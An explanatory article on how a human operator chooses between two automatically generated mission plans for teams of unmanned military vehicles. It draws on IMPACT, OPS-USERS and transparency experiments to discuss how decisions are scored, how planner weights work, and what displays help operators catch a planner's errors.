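# Choosing between two machine-made plans for unmanned military vehicles: what a human operator can and cannot check

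## The operator's task and where it came from

Software can plan a mission for a team of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. It assigns the vehicles to tasks, works out their routes and estimates how the mission will go. In one common experimental arrangement, this software, the planner, shows a human operator two complete plans. It recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as an alternative. The operator picks one and the vehicles carry it out. Defence researchers in the United States and Australia have studied this task in simulators since the mid-2010s, mostly to learn what a display must show for people to choose well. People often describe the operator's choice as human control over the system, so the task also matters to the debate over "meaningful human control", a contested standard for how much human judgement the use of a weapon requires.

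An invented mission, put together largely from parts of the real experiments, illustrates the task. The operator sits in front of a map of a coastal base and monitors the vehicles' positions and condition. Four short messages come in. A patrol reports thick fog along the shore. A mechanic reports that a ground vehicle is back in service. The commander writes that, for the rest of the day, a thorough search matters more than a fast one. The last message is about a gate on the far side of the base. The operator then receives an instruction to find a man just seen near the pier.

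The planner offers two plans. Plan A sends Hawk, the fastest aircraft, and Panther, a ground vehicle that is fast on the base road. Plan B sends a slower aircraft with an infrared camera, and a boat to watch the waterline. The planner recommends Plan A because its vehicles will arrive first. An operator who remembers the commander's message should pick Plan B, but one who has forgotten it, or who assumes that the planner took it into account, will probably pick Plan A. The operator selects either plan with one click, the vehicles move off, and the next messages start to arrive.

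The laboratory version is close to this. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes participants who monitored the vehicles, read four intelligence messages of which only two mattered, and then followed or rejected the planner's recommendation after weighing speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. The planner's mistakes also resembled those in the example. In the experiment reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), the recommendation was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent (what the commander wants the mission to achieve). An operator who read the messages properly could therefore choose a better plan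 than the one the planner recommended.

### From piloting to supervising

The task exists because of a staffing problem. Most unmanned systems in use need a crew of several people, according to *One-Control Many*, an undated project page from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Even with only two people per vehicle, a dozen vehicles would need 24 people, who would then have to coordinate with one another. The Sandia project set out to let one operator run a team of three to six ground and air vehicles.

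Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management*, an overview of the US Army Research Laboratory's programme, say it is "difficult at best" for one operator to run many different vehicles efficiently. Their answer is to put software between the person and the vehicles, either as a single agent or as several agents with separate jobs, such as managing the vehicles, planning and monitoring the mission. Cummings, How and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, regard automated planners as critical to such systems because they are better than people at routing and allocating resources when there are many variables and little time.

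The operator no longer steers the vehicles but does what engineers call supervisory control: giving commands, watching what the system does with them, and giving new ones. Bhaskara points out that one person in charge of many vehicles with different limits still has to replan and reassign them as the situation changes, and that this workload can make the operator lose track of what is going on. The operator also has more to monitor as the automation does more. Supervisory control can lead to complacency, or a slow loss of the skills needed to take over.

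The two-plan experiments came out of a US project called IMPACT, the Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies ("UxV" stands for an unmanned vehicle of any type). The Department of Defense funded it under its Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) led the work. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) described the goal as a prototype interface through which one operator could supervise a mixed team of vehicles instead of driving each one by hand. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reported that the approach supported effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles defending a simulated base.

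An operator using the IMPACT control station could call a "play", a ready-made template for a common manoeuvre, and then modify it. The two-plan experiments cover only the point in that work when finished plans are on the screen and someone has to choose between them. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, for instance, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) kept the base-defence setting and studied how people's decisions changed with the planner's transparency, meaning how much of its goals, reasoning and predictions the display shows. This narrower task makes decisions easy to score, but it also removes some of the things an operator might do about a bad plan, such as repairing it.

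The aim behind IMPACT persists. AFRL's *Project BOAR* (2024), a factsheet, describes a system for assigning tasks to land, air, sea and undersea vehicles from one central station, with the machines doing the low-level work so that one person can direct several vehicles at once. The demonstrations so far look modest by comparison. Small drones inspected a roof and helped to watch over a marathon and an air show at US bases.

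### Choosing, approving, vetoing and monitoring

Several quite different arrangements are called human control, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing.

Whether the operator is choosing between Plan A and Plan B or approving a single plan, nothing starts until the operator acts. With two plans, the operator can compare them, and a difference can draw attention to something that would look unremarkable in either plan alone. With a single plan, the operator has to imagine the alternative, and rejecting the plan means waiting for another or making one. Under time pressure, that is a strong reason to approve it.

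With a veto, the plan runs unless the operator stops it, so the result is the same whether the operator checked the plan and was satisfied or was looking at another screen. In monitoring, the operator has no set moment of decision, but watches the system act and steps in if something seems wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot meant to accompany soldiers on foot. They write that the soldier's function is "purely monitoring" as long as the robot acts as the soldier intended. Bhaskara's review separates a study of that robot from the choosing tasks because the participants followed the robot along a route with obstacles and answered questions about it, but did not choose between two plans.

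The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not help much here, because the two-plan task can fit either. It is a supervisory task, and Bhaskara treats supervisory control as another name for having a human "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop". But in arguments about weapons, "in the loop" usually means that the system waits for a person to act, as the planner does. It is safer to describe what the planner does by default than to rely on either label.

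These arrangements can overlap. Bhaskara groups a convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues with the two-plan studies. In that experiment, the software recommended a change of route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The alternative was, in effect, to stay on the original road, so the task was close to approving or refusing a single proposal. Any choice between two plans also becomes approval of one as soon as the operator stops looking at Plan B.

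### How to score the operator's decisions

On each mission, the recommendation is either right or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues name these outcomes using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. They treat a correct recommendation as the signal, so accepting one is a hit and rejecting one is a miss. Accepting a wrong recommendation is a false alarm, and rejecting one is a correct rejection.

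Reliability is the share of missions on which the planner's recommendation is right. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, it was five in eight, or 62.5%. Experimenters can calculate this figure because they decide beforehand which plan is right. Outside the laboratory, reliability is much harder to measure because the vehicles carry out only one of the two plans, and nobody sees how the other would have gone.

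Suppose that an operator handles 100 missions with a planner whose reliability is 80%. The numbers are invented.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, here 13 out of 20, or 65%. Together, these make 85 right choices out of 100.

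That total of 85 overstates the operator's contribution, because accepting Plan A every time without reading anything would have given 80 right choices. The operator caught 13 bad plans but rejected 8 good ones, for a net gain of five. If the planner were right on 95 missions out of 100 and the operator caught bad plans and rejected good ones at the same rates, the operator would make about 89 right choices, while accepting every plan would give 95. The human check would then reduce the number of right choices. It might still be worth having if the few bad plans it stopped would have done much more harm than rejecting the good ones did, but a count of right choices doesn't measure that harm.

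The hit rate and the correct rejection rate therefore have to be read together, and two further measures do this. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the operator tells right recommendations from wrong ones, apart from any general tendency to agree. Agreement bias, written c, is that general tendency: how readily the operator accepts a recommendation whether it is right or wrong. Both use the hit rate, H, and the false alarm rate, F, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts (here 7 out of 20, or 35%):

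d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. For the operator in the table, d′ is about 1.67 and c is about −0.45. A d′ of zero would mean the operator accepted wrong plans as often as right ones. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting plans.

Suppose a second operator has the same d′ of 1.67 but a c of zero. This operator accepts about 64 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects about 16 of the 20 wrong ones, which is three more wrong recommendations rejected than the first operator managed, but also eight more right ones. The second operator is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, just less willing to accept them. An experiment that reported only the correct rejection rate would make the second operator look like the better checker.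 If a new display raises correct rejections, it may have helped people see faults, or it may just have made them more suspicious. Measuring both d′ and c distinguishes these two effects.

Agreement bias is a pattern in the operator's answers, a lean towards accepting recommendations. Some readiness to agree is sensible when four recommendations in five are right. Automation bias concerns how the operator reaches an answer, and means using a machine's advice in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Chen and colleagues list two sorts of error that come from overreliance on automation. An operator makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the automation raised no alert, and an error of commission by following the automation despite signs that it is wrong. Choosing Plan A with the commander's message still on the screen is an error of commission, the sort that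 the two-plan task is best at exposing.

Lucky or lazy agreement is much harder to detect. Chen and colleagues separate how many sources an operator consults from whether the operator follows the advice. Suppose one operator reads all four messages before accepting Plan A, and another accepts it without reading any. If Plan A is right, the table shows a hit for both. Their scores can differ only when the planner is wrong, which may not happen for a long time if the planner is good.

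Chen and colleagues' own scheme includes a fifth outcome, in which the operator overrides a wrong recommendation and replaces it with something else that is wrong. The four-way score in the table omits this outcome because rejecting a wrong Plan A means taking Plan B, and taking Plan B counts as a success. On a real mission, however, the planner may have built both plans on the same out-of-date map or the same misreading of the commander's order. The operator would then have no right plan to pick, however carefully they compared the two.

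## What the planner settles before the operator chooses

The faults that two plans can share come from what the planner works with. The planners in these experiments, which predate those built on language models, need a model of the world, a list of tasks, constraints that no plan may break, an objective that scores each plan, and a method of searching for a high-scoring plan. Other people settle most of this before the operator sees either plan.

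### How a planner builds a plan

Cummings and colleagues built OPS-USERS (the Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), a planner for a team of vehicles that search an area for moving targets, track the ones they find, and attack hostile ones if the operator approves.

OPS-USERS first models the world, treating terrain and fixed obstacles as already known. It divides the area into cells and gives each cell a probability of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle's sensor covers part of a cell, the planner multiplies that probability by the share of the cell left uncovered, so a 20% chance drops to 5% once a vehicle has seen three-quarters of the cell. The probabilities also spread into neighbouring cells over time, at a rate that depends on how fast the people preparing the mission expected the targets to move.

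This is a sensible way to handle hidden targets, but the model assumes that targets do not try to evade the vehicles. It also ignores uncertainty about the vehicles themselves, so it treats an aircraft that may be about to break down the same as a sound one. That matters outside a simulator. In *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012) used outdoor flight tests to examine how vehicle failures and an uncertain environment affect a system of this sort. The model is even less complete under water. According to the survey *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020), current technology can forecast only some of the ways in which the ocean varies.

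The list of tasks is also settled before the operator chooses a plan. OPS-USERS schedules refuelling and return visits to known targets by itself, while the operator can add areas to search and has to confirm that a target is hostile. A planner cannot allow for a job that is not on the list. In the coastal-base mission, if responding to the message about the gate had required a vehicle and no one had entered that as a task, neither plan would have assigned one.

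Each vehicle must get back to base before its fuel runs out, and OPS-USERS treats this as a hard constraint. A no-fly zone would normally be a hard constraint too. The planner discards any plan that breaks one, rather than giving it a bad score, so the operator never sees that plan.

The planner must then score the remaining plans. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, explain that the original OPS-USERS objective favoured schedules that assigned more tasks, with more credit for high-priority ones, and that kept switching times between vehicles short. Somebody had to decide how many low-priority tasks are worth one high-priority task. With a fixed objective, that decision applies to every mission, regardless of the commander's priorities.

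The last step is to search the possible plans. If five vehicles each go to a different one of five sites, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible assignments. If one vehicle may visit several sites, and the order of its visits matters, there are 15,120. Neither figure includes the choice of routes or speeds.

OPS-USERS chooses among these possibilities with a kind of auction. The software on each vehicle picks the tasks that would add most to the score of its own plan, and bids the amount that each would add. The highest bid wins the task, and the rounds continue until no two vehicles claim the same one. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than a second. The resulting schedule is free of conflicts as long as the vehicles can communicate, but it isn't necessarily the best one. Planning a path to look for new targets takes much more computing, because the work grows exponentially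 with the length of the path. In the experiment, the software looked only four waypoints ahead, so a promising area further away had no effect on where a vehicle went next.

The operator sees two of the 120 assignments. Atyabi and colleagues reproduce Tom Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which has separate levels for a computer that offers alternatives, one that narrows down the choices and one that suggests a single action. The planner has already discarded 118 assignments and recommended one of the remaining two, even though a screen showing Plan A and Plan B looks like a computer offering alternatives.

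### Where the second plan comes from

The easiest way to get a Plan B is to keep the second-best plan, but it is often nearly the same as the best one. Suppose the best of the 120 assignments sends two similar aircraft to two neighbouring sites. Swapping the two aircraft adds a few seconds of flight, so the swapped version may well rank second, ahead of every plan that is substantially different. If an operator distrusts Plan A because it relies on those aircraft in fog, Plan B will have the same problem.

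In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, Roth and Schulte (2022) describe planning software they built for a helicopter crew that shares its three drones with other units. They argue that people usually look for an acceptable plan rather than the best possible one, so someone who rejects a plan probably dislikes something specific about it, and a close copy is likely to have the same fault. Their software therefore works out the best plan for each drone separately, so its three proposals always differ at least in which drone does the job.

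However, requiring the plans to differ means that if only one of the three drones suits the job, the other two proposals will be poor. A poor Plan B can then make a mediocre Plan A look better than it is. The planner's designers also have to decide what counts as different, because two plans that use different drones may still follow the same exposed route.

Another method is to search twice with different weights, for example once to favour speed and once to favour staying hidden. Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) compared four ways to display plans with such trade-offs. Each task had eight possible plans, which varied in points, time, fuel and chance of detection. The screen showed the plan with the most points, the four plans with the most points, the four plans that were each best on one factor, or all eight. Showing a single plan was significantly less effective than any of the other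 displays. This is a good reason to show alternatives, but the experiment didn't test how a planner should generate them, since all eight plans already existed.

OPS-USERS offers a choice between a newly proposed schedule and the one the vehicles are already following. In the version that Cummings and colleagues tested, a button flashed when a new schedule's predicted performance was 10% higher than the current one's, and the operator then decided whether to switch. The prediction came from the planner's own objective, so if that objective was based on the wrong things, the button would flash for the wrong plans.

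### How the weights decide, and what they cannot bring back

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A planner scores each plan on time and on the risk that an enemy detects the vehicles, with lower scores being better. It multiplies each score by a weight, with the two weights adding up to 1, and recommends the plan with the lowest total. Plan A is quick but exposed, and Plan B is slow but well hidden. The operator does not see a third plan, Plan C.

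| Plan | Time | Detection risk | Total, weight on time 0.7 | Total, weight on time 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.645 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.705 | 0.575 |
| C (removed) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.580 | 0.500 |

With a weight of 0.7 on time, Plan A's total is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.645, and the planner recommends it over Plan B, which totals 0.705. With a weight of 0.5, Plan B has the lower total, 0.575 against 0.675. If w is the weight on time, Plan A scores 0.75 − 0.15w and Plan B scores 0.25 + 0.65w, and the two are equal when w is 0.625. Moving the weight from 0.63 to 0.62 therefore changes the recommendation from Plan A to Plan B, even if the vehicles, the weather and the enemy stay the same.

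An operator who can see the weights can at least question them. If the commander has just said that staying hidden matters more than speed, a weight of 0.7 on time looks wrong, and the operator has a reason to take Plan B. Given only the totals, the operator would have to guess whether the weights matched the commander's priorities.

The planner's recommendation depends on how the engineers scale the scores as well as on the weights. Suppose Plan A's time score of 0.60 means 18 minutes out of a limit of 30, and Plan B's 0.90 means 27 minutes. If the engineers had divided by 60 minutes instead, the time scores would be 0.30 and 0.45. With time still weighted at 0.7, Plan A's total would be 0.435 and Plan B's 0.390, so the planner would recommend Plan B instead. The display could show the same weights in both cases.

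Plan C has a lower total than both of the others at either weight, and at any weight on time between 0.2 and about 0.82. It is nearly as fast as Plan A and nearly as well hidden as Plan B because it crosses a strip of land that was a no-fly zone until yesterday. Nobody updated the map, so the planner rejected Plan C before scoring it.

The operator cannot get Plan C back by disputing the weights. Comparing the two visible plans does not help either, because both go round the strip, so neither looks odd.

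A mission planner could expose this kind of error by showing some plans that violate constraints, with a warning. Clare and colleagues describe a scheduler that Howe and co-workers developed for the US Air Force's satellite control network. It recommended plans even when none could satisfy every constraint, and the user picked the best one and then modified it. A mission planner could similarly show Plan C with a note that it crosses a no-fly zone, and someone who knew that the restriction had ended could then correct the map. But an operator in a hurry might accept a plan that violates a constraint that still applies, so this approach would suit some constraints much better than others.

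### Changing a plan instead of choosing one

The most obvious remedy is to reject both plans, but this helps only if the vehicles then have something reasonable to do. In OPS-USERS, the operator can cancel and the vehicles continue with their current schedule. When the mission is to find a man who was near the pier a minute ago, there may be no current schedule worth keeping, and each minute without a plan sets back the search.

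Asking for a new plan is better, as long as the operator can tell the planner what was wrong with the old one. Otherwise, another search with the same map, tasks and weights may well return the same plan. Roth and Schulte let the helicopter crew name the drone that should take the new task, and the planner would find the best plan that used it. The crew could also say where in the schedule the task should go.

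Ten military helicopter pilots tried this arrangement in a simulator, and also tried choosing from unranked alternatives and planning by hand. They took about 25 seconds to deal with a request by hand, 18 seconds with alternatives and 17 seconds with a proposed plan. They rated their workload lowest with the proposal. But when the simulation froze and they had to mark the drones' positions on an empty map, their errors were largest after working with proposals. Roth and Schulte suggest that working through the decision helps people remember the plan. The paper first describes its results as non-significant trends and later calls some of the differences significant. Given that inconsistency and the small sample, the recall result justifies some caution about proposed plans but not much more.

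An operator can also edit a plan directly. In OPS-USERS, the operator drags an unassigned task into a triangle on the screen, and the planner tries to build a schedule that includes it. Coloured shapes show how much area the current, proposed and edited schedules would search and how many tasks of each priority they would complete. If the task won't fit because of time, fuel or other priorities, it pops back out. The operator then knows that something is blocking the task, which two finished plans would not show. Editing changes only which tasks are in the plan, and the vehicles' software still decides which vehicle does each one.

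Cummings and colleagues tested the value of this kind of intervention. Participants supervised two unarmed aircraft, an armed aircraft and a boat in three ten-minute simulated missions, and were prompted every 30, 45 or 120 seconds to consider a new schedule. Only nine of the 31 participants consistently looked at the new schedules when prompted, and the analysis covers only those nine. These nine disagreed with about 30% of the planner's schedules and made slightly modified ones of their own. For comparison, one perfectly obedient operator completed 27 runs, accepting every schedule almost instantly and never adding a search task.

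The nine searched up to 30% more of the area than the obedient operator, although they had no significant advantage when prompts came every 120 seconds. They also found more than 20% more targets at all three intervals, and up to 50% more at best. They did no better at tracking targets or neutralising hostile ones. The planner tracked targets between 79% and 99% of the time without help.

This fits what the planner could and couldn't do. It planned only a few waypoints ahead, so a person could help by sending vehicles to a distant area or back to one that deserved a second look. Tracking several moving targets with a few vehicles is mostly fast calculation, so the human had little to add. Once the operator had identified a target as hostile, neutralising it followed simple rules, which left little to improve in the planner's part.

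The size of the gain is less certain. The nine were the strongest performers, and they were compared with one person who deliberately contributed nothing. They could add search tasks as well as edit schedules, so the extra targets they found don't measure the effect of editing alone. The other 22 participants, who ignored the planner or went along with it only some of the time, performed significantly worse than the nine. Cummings and colleagues also cite earlier research in which operators who refused to work with the planner lowered the whole system's performance and increased their own workload. The 50% figure shows what good intervention can achieve with this planner, but an average operator may achieve much less.

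### Changing the planner's priorities

Editing a schedule fixes only that schedule. If the planner's objective has the wrong priorities, the operator will have to keep making the same correction, and it would make more sense to change the objective. Clare and colleagues tested this approach with OPS-USERS and 30 participants, almost all without military experience. One group used a fixed objective. Another could choose one of five priorities at a time: covering area, carrying out search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The third group could choose any combination of the five.

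A priority had a weight of 1.0 if the operator selected it and 0.05 if not. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero when turned off so that the planner would not schedule attacks without permission. These settings had large side effects. For example, if the operator selected only area coverage, the vehicles would ignore search tasks the operator had created and stop actively tracking targets they had already found.

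Each participant completed two 20-minute missions, one with constant rules of engagement and one where new rules arrived every five minutes. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, although the participants who could combine priorities rated their own performance and confidence highest. These participants did seem to follow the mission better. They updated the status of unknown targets more accurately than the fixed-objective group and answered questions about the mission more accurately than the single-priority group.

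The single-priority group had more mixed results. In the mission with changing rules, these operators found more targets during the first five minutes, when their orders put searching first. But three of the ten destroyed a hostile target while the rules still forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. They also had to keep switching priorities to get an acceptable plan, averaging 28.3 changes per mission, compared with 12.4 for operators who could combine priorities. Clare and colleagues think the extra interaction probably made errors more likely, although they say inexperience or insufficient training could also have contributed.

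Access to the weights did not make the planner easy to understand, either. One participant who could combine priorities complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Another, in the single-priority group, could not see why the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed idle. A constraint such as fuel may have been a good reason, but the priorities on the screen would not have shown it.

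In an earlier experiment by Forest and co-workers, which Clare and colleagues summarise, six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft before take-off. They were told to maximise the value of the targets and minimise mission time. On those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. However, the participants said afterwards that they had also considered other factors and set their own tolerance for risk.

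If the instructions covered everything that mattered, those six people made the plans worse, giving up time and target value for nothing. But if a commander would also have cared about losing aircraft, some of their plans may have been better than they scored. A planner will usually optimise its objective better than a person would. Knowing that the objective is missing something, such as a new order, is therefore a much better reason to change the weights than a general feeling that the plan could be improved.

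### Agreeing on plays in advance

People can also settle some of these questions before the mission, when they have time to debate them. A sports team does this with a playbook, so when the coach calls a play by name, the players already know the aim and their roles. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applied this idea to teams of unmanned vehicles, and Draper and colleagues later used plays in IMPACT.

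The theory behind this comes from Miller and Parasuraman's *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*. They argue that a supervisor and a subordinate need a shared model of the work that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, so the supervisor can delegate at different levels. An operator might order a search of the shoreline and leave the rest to the planner, or also specify the infrared aircraft and the order of its visits to the piers. Miller and Parasuraman expect this flexibility to improve awareness and performance while keeping the workload manageable, and they describe a prototype for planning uninhabited aircraft missions.

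A play can include its own priorities. "Search quietly", for instance, could give time a low weight, so that the operator doesn't need to adjust anything while messages are coming in. But someone has to have thought of the right play beforehand. Clare and colleagues object that a set of predetermined plays may be too limiting when events are complex and uncertain, because the operator can only pick a play, not tell the planner directly what they want. The planner also fills in the details of any play from its own map, so if that map still contained the old no-fly zone, "Search quietly" would send the vehicles the long way round.

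## What the operator needs to be shown

An operator can catch a mistake like the out-of-date no-fly zone only if the screen shows some sign of it. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, is a widely used guide to what the screen should show. It sorts information into three levels: the planner's goals and proposed actions, its reasoning, and its predictions.

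The levels come from human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. In this theory, people notice things, work out what they mean and then predict what will happen next. Bhaskara gives the example of a pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together and has to infer from their positions what they are trying to do. Chen and colleagues applied the same steps to software, because an operator who relies on a planner has to understand the planner as well as the situation.

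### The SAT model, level by level

Level 1 covers what the planner proposes to do. For the coastal-base mission, the display would show the goal of finding the man, the vehicles in each plan, and each vehicle's job, route, fuel, speed and condition. Chen and colleagues want this information shown partly so that operators can compare it with what they already know. For example, if the display lists a ground vehicle as under repair but the mechanic has just reported it back in service, the operator can tell that the planner is using old data.

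Level 2 covers the reasons for choosing one plan over the other, such as fuel limits, the vehicles' capabilities, the weather and the trade-offs between alternatives. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell that uses the size of a vehicle's icon to show how soon the vehicle could arrive, and the icon's opacity to show how well it suits the task. An operator can see at a glance that the planner passed over the nearest vehicle because it lacked the right equipment. For fuel, Kilgore and Voshell suggest a grid of blocks, with a different colour for each plan and a red line at the point where the vehicle must refuel.

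Seeing the planner's reasons also lets the operator object to them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a planner that lists the three constraints it has considered. An operator who has read the intelligence reports may know that one constraint is unimportant and tell the planner to ignore it. In the no-fly zone example, neither route looks odd on the map, but a level 2 note that a flight restriction had shaped both routes would alert anyone who knew the restriction had ended.

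Knowing where the planner gets its information can also help the operator. Bhaskara describes another model of transparency, by Lyons, which gives the example of a robot that finds emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. Someone who knows this has good reason to doubt the robot once the ground sensors have been compromised.

Level 3 covers what the planner expects to happen if the operator accepts the plan, and how far the operator can rely on that forecast. It includes how long each task will take, how likely the plan is to succeed and what could make the forecast wrong. A display might show a timeline for each vehicle, or a wide band around a route that a vehicle may not follow exactly. It might also use colours to mark how reliable each input is, so that the operator notices when a forecast depends on a very old weather report.

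Uncertainty is the hardest part to display. Chen and colleagues say the research is "anything but clear" about the best way to do it, but they suggest using ranges instead of single probabilities, and graphics instead of numbers. People misread extreme probabilities especially badly. The same improvement looks slight as a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99, but fivefold as a rise in odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues also recommend giving the chance of success rather than failure in military settings, because people take more risks when they are thinking about losses. This may curb an operator's risk-taking, but it could also make a doubtful plan easier to accept.

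The levels are separate kinds of information, and a display does not need all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely result (level 3). Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. The experiments usually add each level to the ones below it, so a display with predictions also includes reasons and gives the operator more to read. If people do worse with it, the cause may be the predictions or the amount of information.

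### The IMPACT experiments

Mercado and colleagues had each participant use three versions of a planning display, with eight missions on each. One version showed only the plans, such as which sector a vehicle would search. Another added the reasons for the plans, using a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic with wedges of different sizes and colours. These reasons covered speed, coverage, the vehicles' capabilities and the environment. The fullest version also marked uncertain information by making the relevant wedge or vehicle icon see-through and adding a line of text, for example that fog might affect speed in a way the planner could not predict.

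Bhaskara's review reports that participants accepted 87% of the right recommendations and rejected 67% of the wrong ones when the display showed reasons. It gives these rates as 11 and 12 points higher than with the plans-only display, which puts that display at 76% and 55%. When the display showed uncertainty as well as reasons, participants accepted 89% of the right recommendations and rejected 81% of the wrong ones. The other columns in the table are calculated from these rates and the mix of five right and three wrong recommendations in each block. The values of d′ and c are approximate because they come from group averages, not each person's answers.

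| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right choices in 8 missions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 | 2.10 | −0.17 |

Someone who always accepted Plan A would have made five right choices out of eight. Participants did barely better than that when the screen showed only the plans. With the fullest display, they made almost seven right choices.

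With the fuller displays, operators' sensitivity (their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones) more than doubled, while their bias toward agreeing changed fairly little, so the displays did not just make them more suspicious. Nearly all the benefit of the uncertainty information came on missions where the planner was wrong. It raised correct rejections by 14 points and correct acceptances by only 2.

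This improvement did not come with slower decisions, and neither participants' own ratings nor the objective measures showed a higher workload. However, in an experiment by Helldin and co-workers, summarised in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

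The results on trust are harder to interpret. Mercado and colleagues asked people separately how much they trusted the system's analysis of information and its choice of plan. The display made no difference to trust in the analysis, but trust in the choice was higher with the fullest display than with the plans alone. The planner was right on five missions out of eight with every display, so better performance can't explain the extra trust. Chen and colleagues had warned that more transparency should make people trust an unreliable system less. People may have trusted the planner more because the fullest display showed its limits, which would be reasonable. We can't tell from the trust ratings whether this was the reason, and the correct rejection rate is better evidence that people relied on the planner at the right times.

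Even the most basic display that Stowers and co-workers tested gave reasons, by showing how heavily the planner weighted time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. A fuller version added a forecast of how well each plan would do on those four measures, with a sentence predicting, for example, that Hawk would arrive first. The fullest version also named an uncertainty and the assumption the planner had made about it. In one of Bhaskara's examples, the length of the search was uncertain, and the planner assumed that the vehicles would find the man quickly. An operator who has just read that the man has disappeared into fog can see that this assumption is probably wrong.

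Stowers and colleagues tested 53 students on three blocks of eight missions, with Plan A right on five missions in each block. The students made more right choices as the display became more transparent (F(2,104) = 10.31). If the display had no effect, an F value this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. The result also implies that the display accounted for about a sixth of the variation in scores that remained after adjusting for differences in students' overall performance. Measured workload did not rise, but the students took a few seconds longer to respond.

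The students' total score does not show whether they accepted more good plans or rejected more bad ones. In an earlier report on the interface, covered in Bhaskara's review, participants accepted the most correct recommendations with the fullest display and the fewest when shown only the reasons. That report gave no statistics for the difference.

Participants did not necessarily like the display that helped them most. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface built on the SAT model, found that usability seemed to fall when the display showed uncertainty, even though performance improved. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warned that showing uncertainty might reduce both usability and trust. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), trust stopped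 rising once the display showed uncertainty. A designer who chose between these displays by asking operators which they preferred could easily choose the one that helped them less.

In another IMPACT experiment, after the participant had chosen a plan, the planner sent a message that either criticised or praised it. The framing changed agreement and ratings but not accuracy. The wording of a message can evidently affect how people respond to a planner without helping them choose better.

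These experiments are good evidence that people can use extra information, but only under fairly favourable conditions. Stowers and colleagues tested students, who may not read a commander's message as a trained operator would. Each block had three wrong recommendations, so a participant's correct rejection rate for a block could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Averages across 53 people are much steadier, but the experiment provides little evidence about which individuals check well. The planner was also wrong on three missions in eight, which gave participants plenty of reason to stay alert.

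An attentive participant could also find the errors from later information or the commander's instructions. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the planner's supporting information was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong, so participants never saw a false reason or a forecast based on an old map. The experiments therefore measured whether people could combine a true explanation with information from another source, which is easier than noticing that the explanation itself is wrong.

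### When more information did not help

Wright and co-workers got a different result in their convoy experiments, in which software called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Each participant used one of three versions. The simplest gave only the recommendation. The second added the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the third also showed how old the report was, for instance one hour. Meanwhile, participants had other tasks, including answering messages from command and watching for threats.

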